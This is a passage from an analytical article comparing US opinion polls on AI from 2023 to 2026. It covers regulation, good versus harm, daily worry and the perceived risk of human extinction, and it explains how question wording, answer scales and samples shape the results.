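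Other polls from 2023 also suggest that the scale explains only part of the gap. Ten days after Rethink Priorities' poll, Fox News asked voters by telephone whether AI was a good or a bad thing for society. Fox did not offer "about equal" as an answer, and 38% said good, far above 9%, while 46% said bad. Adding a neutral answer should lower both figures, which could explain why 31% of Rethink Priorities' respondents expected more harm, but not why 48% expected more good.

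The rest of the difference may come from the sample. MITRE also surveyed 200 people who worked in technology and followed it closely. Of these, 79% were willing to rely on AI for everyday tasks, compared with 48% of the public, and 91% wanted regulation, compared with 82%. Rethink Priorities' results differ from Monmouth's in the same two directions, as would be expected if people on Prolific think somewhat like technology workers.

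But online volunteers are not always optimistic about AI. YouGov, which also uses an opt-in panel, found in June 2023 that 29% expected AI to have positive effects on society and 35% expected negative ones. The answer scale and the sample probably both contributed to Rethink Priorities' figure, in unknown proportions. Offering Monmouth's three answers to people on Prolific would separate the two effects. If about 10% chose "more good", the scale would be responsible, and if nearly half did, the sample would be.

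Until someone does that, the 48% is weak evidence that Americans were optimistic about AI in 2023. The differences between groups are somewhat more reliable, because everyone answered the same question. Men were more optimistic than women, who chose the neutral and negative answers more often. Democrats and Republicans were more positive than independents, mainly because independents chose the neutral answer more often.

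### Opinion on regulation in 2026

Most Americans still want more regulation of AI. Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a March telephone poll of 1,397 adults, found that 74% thought the government was not doing enough to regulate AI and 13% thought it was, compared with 69% and 15% in April 2025. In the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact*, 65% said the government had done too little, as did majorities of Democrats, independents and Republicans. Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reported in October that 12% wanted less regulation and 66% wanted more, up six points from December 2025.

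These figures aren't directly comparable with Rethink Priorities' 70%. A person can want more regulation than exists now without wanting a federal agency to approve AI products, and someone who wanted such an agency in 2023 might be satisfied if the government adopted other rules. The increases within Quinnipiac's and Navigator's polls are better evidence of change, though both are small.

The party gap also depends on the question. Quinnipiac found that 88% of Democrats and 59% of Republicans thought the government was doing too little, a difference of 29 points. In Navigator's poll, 74% of Democrats and 61% of Republicans wanted more regulation, a difference of 13 points. Republicans may be reluctant to criticise a government led by their own party, even if they want stricter rules. Labow reports that in the AP-NORC poll of September 2026, 39% said neither party could do a good job of handling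 AI.

The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) reports that likely voters preferred mandatory safety and security standards to every other option in a series of forced choices. "Mandatory safety standards" is an attractive name for a policy, so the result needs confirmation from a pollster with no stake in it.

### Good and harm in 2026

Quinnipiac also found in March that 55% of adults expected AI to do more harm than good in their day-to-day lives, while 34% expected more good than harm. A year earlier, 44% had expected more harm and 38% had expected more good.

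The difference between the 48% in Rethink Priorities' poll and the 34% in Quinnipiac's does not show that optimism has fallen. Quinnipiac offered no middle answer and asked about people's own lives, while Monmouth had asked about society as a whole. Answers also vary greatly by subject. In the same Quinnipiac poll, 64% expected AI to do more harm than good in education, but only 45% expected this in health care, where 43% expected more good.

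Gallup has repeated its question since 2023, so its figures are the best guide to how opinion has changed. Gallup's *Americans Express Real Concerns About Artificial Intelligence* reports that 40% of adults thought AI did more harm than good in 2023 and 31% did in 2024. Its *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) reports that the share was still 31% in 2025 and rose to 39% in 2026, when 52% saw equal amounts of harm and good and 9% saw more good. The overall share seeing more harm is therefore almost the same as in 2023, but among those aged 18 to 29 it rose from 30% to 47%.

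Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, compared five surveys from that year, all based on random samples, and negative views of AI outnumbered positive ones in all five. The share with a positive view was only 9% in the Gallup survey and in one by Pew, both of which offered a middle answer. It was much higher when people had to choose. In an October Ipsos poll for ABC News and *The Washington Post*, for example, 42% called AI good for society and 57% called it bad, according to Political Wire's *Most Americans Say AI Is Bad for Society* (2026).

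Some polls still find that most people are optimistic. Just Capital (2026), a non-profit that studies how companies behave, found in April that 70% of the public expected AI to be a net positive for society within five years, up from 58% in autumn 2025. Asking about the next five years may have led people to think about what AI could become instead of what it does now. But Quinnipiac also asked about the future, and found that expectations worsened over the year to March. Just Capital's result is a reason not to dismiss Rethink Priorities' 48% as a fluke, but the random-sample surveys that Roser compared are a better guide to what the public thinks.

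## Everyday worry and the likelihood of extinction

A person can expect AI to do more harm than good without thinking that it will end humanity. But when YouGov (2023) polled Americans on 3 April 2023, nearly half were concerned about "the possibility that AI will cause the end of the human race" (19% very concerned and 27% somewhat concerned). Another 40% had little or no concern, and the rest were unsure.

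The pause question had come just before this one and could have alarmed people, so YouGov moved it later in its second April poll. That poll covered nine possible causes of extinction, and YouGov did not ask the 10% who had already called extinction by AI impossible how concerned they were about AI. Again, 46% were very (18%) or somewhat (28%) concerned. In response to a new question, which set no time limit, 44% said AI was at least somewhat likely to end humanity.

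In the same poll, only 43% were at least somewhat concerned about the human race ending from any cause, yet 66% were concerned about nuclear weapons ending it. These answers are inconsistent, because one cause cannot be more of a threat than all causes together. YouGov attributes the inconsistency to the conjunction fallacy, the mistake of judging a specific event more likely than a broader event that includes it. Naming a cause probably makes extinction easier to imagine. The AI question also named a cause, so its results may overstate concern.

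### Separating worry from likelihood

Elsey and Moss also thought the word "concerned" was ambiguous. People who chose it might have meant that extinction was likely, that it would be terrible, or that they felt anxious about it. Someone who puts the risk at one in a thousand could reasonably answer "very concerned" because extinction would be so bad. Rethink Priorities therefore asked separately about worry in daily life and about the likelihood of extinction.

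The worry question covered any negative effects of AI on the respondent's life or on society. According to AI Impacts, 27% did not worry at all, 44% worried a little, 21% a fair amount, 7% a lot and 1% nearly all the time. Evidently, people can express concern about AI in a poll without worrying about it much day to day. Since the question included every kind of harm, the share who regularly worried about extinction must have been smaller than the 29% who worried at least a fair amount.

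It is harder to say whether 29% is low, because Elsey and Moss did not ask how much people worried about anything else, and there may be few public issues that most people think about every day. Worry varied little between demographic groups. People with no more than a high-school education were slightly more likely not to worry at all, and people with higher incomes were slightly more likely to worry a little.

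Of these three beliefs, expecting AI to do more harm than good predicted worry best, followed by expecting extinction within 50 years and then expecting AI to surpass human intelligence. Elsey and Moss suggest that losing a job is easier to picture than extinction, and that people may dwell on job loss because they could do something to prepare. They also give another explanation that is at least as plausible. The good-or-harm question covers every possible effect of AI, so it overlaps more with the worry question, which is about negative effects in general.

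### Extinction within 10 and 50 years

In Rethink Priorities' poll, an estimated 9% of adults thought AI was at least moderately likely to cause human extinction within 10 years, and 22% thought the same about the next 50 years. On both questions, most people chose "not at all likely" or "only slightly likely", and "not at all likely" was the most common answer.

The rise from 9% to 22% does not require people to think that AI will become more dangerous. If the risk is the same in every decade, the risk over 50 years is

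$$P_{50} = 1 - (1 - P_{10})^5$$

where $P_{10}$ is the risk over 10 years. A person who thinks the risk is 5% per decade should put it at about 23% over 50 years, and might well call the first figure slight and the second moderate.

Different time horizons probably also explain much of the gap between these results and YouGov's 44%. When YouGov asked about extinction from any cause, 18% thought it at least somewhat likely within the next decade and 51% within the next millennium. People who answered the AI question could have had either period in mind, or a longer one.

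The response scales also differed. A person who saw a one-in-ten chance of extinction could have called it "somewhat likely" in YouGov's poll and "only slightly likely" in Rethink Priorities', and so been counted as thinking extinction likely in the first poll but not in the second. A pollster could separate the effect of the time limit from that of the response scale by adding a 50-year limit to YouGov's question and keeping its answer options the same.

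Both polls found that younger people took the idea of AI ending humanity more seriously. YouGov found that 60% of adults under 30 were at least somewhat concerned about it, compared with 30% of those aged 65 and over. Part of this difference is not specific to AI, since young adults were also more than twice as likely to be concerned about extinction in general.

### Expecting AI to become more intelligent than people

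Far more people expected AI to overtake human intelligence than expected it to cause extinction. Elsey and Moss estimated that 67% thought it at least moderately likely that AI would eventually become more intelligent than people. According to AI Impacts, that includes 10% who thought it already was. Another 15% thought it was not at all likely. In YouGov's poll of 3 April, 6% thought AI was already more intelligent and 57% thought it was likely to become so, a similar total.

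At least 45% of adults must therefore have expected superhuman AI but not considered extinction even moderately likely within 50 years. Some may have expected such AI to take more than 50 years to arrive. Others presumably thought people could live safely with machines cleverer than themselves. Women and older people were more sceptical that AI would surpass people, but were relatively supportive of a pause.

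The share of people who think AI is already smarter than humans depends heavily on the question. In August 2023, an Axios and Morning Consult poll in AI Impacts' list asked which was smarter now, and 22% said AI. In early 2026, YouGov found that 19% thought some technology was already more intelligent than people and 46% thought this was likely to happen eventually. The total of 65% was close to the 63% in YouGov's 2023 poll, but the share who thought it had already happened had tripled. The 2026 question asked about any technology, not only AI, which may explain a little of the increase.

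### Did people hide what they thought?

Some respondents might have understated their fear of extinction to avoid seeming unhinged, and others overstated it to avoid seeming naive. To check for this social desirability bias, Elsey and Moss asked people to guess what share of the US population thought AI-caused extinction at least moderately likely within 10 years. The idea is that people who would be embarrassed to admit a view have no reason to lie about how common it is.

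Respondents chose from ranges such as 0–10% and 10–20%, and an estimated 64% of adults would choose one of those two. To turn the ranges into an average, Elsey and Moss fitted a beta distribution, a flexible curve for quantities that lie between 0 and 1. A simple curve of this kind comes close to their results:

$$f(x) = b(1-x)^{b-1} \qquad \text{with } b = 4.56$$

Here $x$ is the guessed share of the population, and $b$ controls how tightly the guesses bunch near zero. Under this curve, 64% of guesses fall below 20%, with a mean of 18% and a median of 14%. The fitted mean was 18% and the fitted median was 13%, while 9% said they held the belief themselves.

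The difference may mean that some people kept their fears to themselves, but careless guessing would also produce a difference in this direction. If the true figure is 9%, a guess can be too low by at most nine points but too high by as many as 91, so bad guesses pull the mean upwards. The median is less sensitive to this, and it was only four points above the direct estimate. Publicity around the pause letter may also have led people to overestimate how common the belief was. Elsey and Moss conclude that they cannot separate these explanations with their data. It is unlikely, though, that a large hidden majority expected extinction, since most people did not think their neighbours expected it either.

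### AI compared with other causes of extinction

When Rethink Priorities asked for the single most likely cause of human extinction, only 4% of respondents chose AI, the lowest share for any of the five specific causes offered. Nuclear war led with 42%, followed by climate change, an asteroid impact and a pandemic (8%). Six percent of Republicans chose AI, compared with 3% of Democrats, partly because far more Democrats chose climate change.

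A reader of Rethink Priorities' post about the poll on the Effective Altruism Forum compared these shares with predictions on Metaculus, a forecasting website. Forecasters there gave AI a 46% chance of being the cause if a global catastrophe occurred. One of the researchers replied that the figures were not comparable, because the poll was about extinction and its 4% was the share of people who ranked AI first, whatever probability they gave it. Many others could have ranked AI second, but the question did not record second choices.

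Suppose, for example, that 60 people rank nuclear war first, AI second and climate change third, while 40 rank climate change first, AI second and nuclear war third. AI's average rank would be 2.0, better than climate change's 2.2, even though nobody ranked AI first.

YouGov's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), an August survey of 1,128 adult citizens, let people choose up to three likely causes of extinction. The table compares it with the 2023 polls.

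| Poll | Question | AI | Nuclear war or weapons | AI's place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YouGov, April 2023 | Concern about each cause | 46% | 66% | 5th of 9 |
| YouGov, April 2023 | Likelihood of each cause | 44% | 70% | 7th of 9 |
| Elsey and Moss, April 2023 | Single likeliest cause | 4% | 42% | 5th of 5 |
| YouGov, August 2025 | Up to three likeliest causes | 16% | 55% | 5th of 11 |

When respondents could choose three threats, AI's share was four times as high as in Rethink Priorities' poll, so second and third choices probably raised it. AI still ranked behind the same four threats. Some of the increase may also reflect growing fear of AI. In Britain, YouGov (2023) has used the three-choice format since 2016, when 5% chose AI, and recorded a sudden ten-point rise in 2023.

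People can take the risk from AI seriously and still rank another threat higher. Someone who thinks AI has a 10% chance of ending humanity and nuclear war a 15% chance would not be among the 4% who ranked AI as the most likely cause.

The choice may also have been partly a political statement. In the forum discussion, the researcher suggested that some people might have picked whatever they thought society should worry about most, or whatever a good member of their own political side would pick. The wide party gap on climate change is consistent with this explanation.

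### Putting a number on the risk

In June 2023, Rethink Priorities surveyed another 2,407 adults on Prolific and asked them to estimate, as a percentage rather than in words, the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. The median estimate was 15% and the mean was 26%. The most common answer was about 1%, and 13% of adults would say exactly zero. A minority gave very large numbers, which raised the mean, so it doesn't reflect the typical view.

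The March survey by Public First (2023) found a much lower median of 1% for the next hundred years, according to AI Impacts, even though it asked about a longer period. Public First offered six fixed answers, of which 1% was the third lowest. People with no particular number in mind may see the middle of such a list as a sensible answer, but choose 10 or 20 to express a small risk when given the whole range from 0 to 100.

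Another difference between the polls is that Rethink Priorities' respondents considered a public statement about extinction from AI in the same survey, which may have raised their estimates. Still, a fifteenfold gap strongly suggests that many people had no definite probability to report. Rethink Priorities cautions that respondents may not understand what their percentages imply, and that different wording or answer options could easily change their answers. The safest conclusion is that most people thought the risk was small but did not rule it out.

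### Extinction risk as a global priority

The statement in the June survey came from the Center for AI Safety, a US non-profit, and many prominent AI researchers had signed it. It called for the world to prioritise reducing the risk of extinction from AI, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Rethink Priorities estimated that 59% of adults agreed with it and 26% disagreed. When the question was about support instead, 58% were in favour and 22% opposed. In other polls that summer, listed by AI Impacts, 55% of adults agreed in a YouGov survey and 70% of voters in one for the AI Policy Institute.

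Agreement was therefore far more common than the belief that extinction was likely. The two results are consistent, because even a small chance of extinction can justify making prevention a priority. Respondents can also call something a priority without giving anything up, and Rethink Priorities notes that people who agree may not support particular policies.

Rethink Priorities then asked a new sample to explain their answers. *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI* sorted the comments of the 31% who disagreed into themes, and a comment could belong to more than one. The most common theme, in 36% of these comments, was that other problems mattered more. In 23%, respondents denied that AI would cause extinction, and in 22% they said that AI was not a threat yet. In about 9%, they said that people would keep AI under control, and in the same share they mentioned AI's benefits.

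Many of those who put other problems first objected specifically to the comparison with nuclear war and pandemics. One wrote, "It's not nuclear war bad". These respondents might have agreed with a statement that only called for reducing the risk.

In June, adults aged 18 to 24 were the most likely to disagree with the statement, although in April younger people had been more inclined to believe in extinction from AI. Among those who disagreed, 43% of younger respondents said that other problems mattered more, compared with 28% of older ones. Young people may have found extinction from AI more plausible than older people did and still put climate change first, which could help explain the June result.

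### How worry changed from 2023 to 2025

Rethink Priorities repeated its worry question in June 2023 and then in Pulse, its recurring survey of US attitudes. The first wave of Pulse, from July to September 2024, included 4,890 adults, and the second, from February to April 2025, included about 5,600.

| Worry about AI in daily life | April 2023 | June 2023 | July–September 2024 | February–April 2025 |
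|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 27% | 24% | 19% | 19% |
| Only a little bit | 44% | 44% | 41% | 37% |
| A fair amount | 21% | 24% | 27% | 29% |
| A lot or nearly all the time | 8% | 8% | 14% | 15% |

Most people still worried little or not at all in 2025, but the majority had shrunk from 71% to 56%. To summarise the change, Rethink Priorities used the probability of superiority. This is the chance that a randomly chosen person from one survey reports more worry than a randomly chosen person from another, with a tie counting as half:

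$$PS = P(A > B) + \tfrac{1}{2}P(A = B)$$

A value of 50% means that neither group tends to worry more. The table has enough data to calculate the figure for 2025 against April 2023. The person from 2025 worries more in about 44% of pairs, and the two give the same answer in about 29%. Adding half of the ties gives 44 + 14.5, or roughly 59%. Rethink Priorities reports the same value and calls the increase modest but reliable. It also says that 57–59% of adults worry more than they would have in 2023. That claim is too strong because the figure includes half of the ties and compares different people.

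Nearly all of the increase in worry had happened by the summer of 2024. The probability of superiority was 58% for the summer 2024 survey compared with April 2023, but only 51% for 2025 compared with 2024. Worry might have been levelling off as people got used to AI.

YouGov (2023) found that 43% of respondents were concerned about AI ending the human race in November 2023, slightly fewer than in April. According to YouGov (2025), the share was down to 37% in March 2025 before it returned to 43% in June. Between April 2023 and early 2025, daily worry about AI rose by 15 points while concern about extinction fell by nine. This supports Elsey and Moss's decision to ask about the two separately. The extra worry probably had more to do with jobs, misinformation and other everyday effects than with extinction.

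### Extinction polls in 2026

Recent polls have found more fear, though most use softer wording than "the end of the human race". A Quinnipiac University poll published on 30 September 2026 found that 38% of adults were very concerned and 35% somewhat concerned that future AI systems "could potentially threaten human survival". The total of 73% is not comparable with YouGov's 46%, because it is easier to be concerned about a potential threat than about AI actually ending humanity. When asked to choose, 52% said they were more concerned about people using AI to harm humanity, and 33% about AI agents doing so on their own.

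The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reported the same month that about two-thirds of respondents saw at least a moderate risk. That is about three times Rethink Priorities' 22%, but the figures aren't directly comparable because a "moderate risk" is different from a "moderately likely" event. People often call a risk serious because the outcome would be very bad, and Rethink Priorities had tried to remove that ambiguity.

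YouGov's original question gives a better comparison over time, and it shows a political split that did not exist in 2023. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that concern rose from 42% to 61% among liberals but barely changed among conservatives, from 45% to 44%. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reports a similar gap, with 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans calling the risks of AI very serious.

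Few voters treat AI as a leading political issue, even among those who think it will probably end humanity. The Argument's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026) describes a survey of 3,008 registered voters, conducted from 29 May to 3 June, in which 27% thought human extinction from AI was likely but only 6% put AI among their two most important issues. The title goes too far, since a voter who ranks AI third may care about it a great deal. But if 25% of voters expected extinction without ranking AI in their top two, only about 2% did both. That is roughly 7% of those who expected extinction, hardly more than the 6% among all voters, which would be strange if most of them held the belief firmly.
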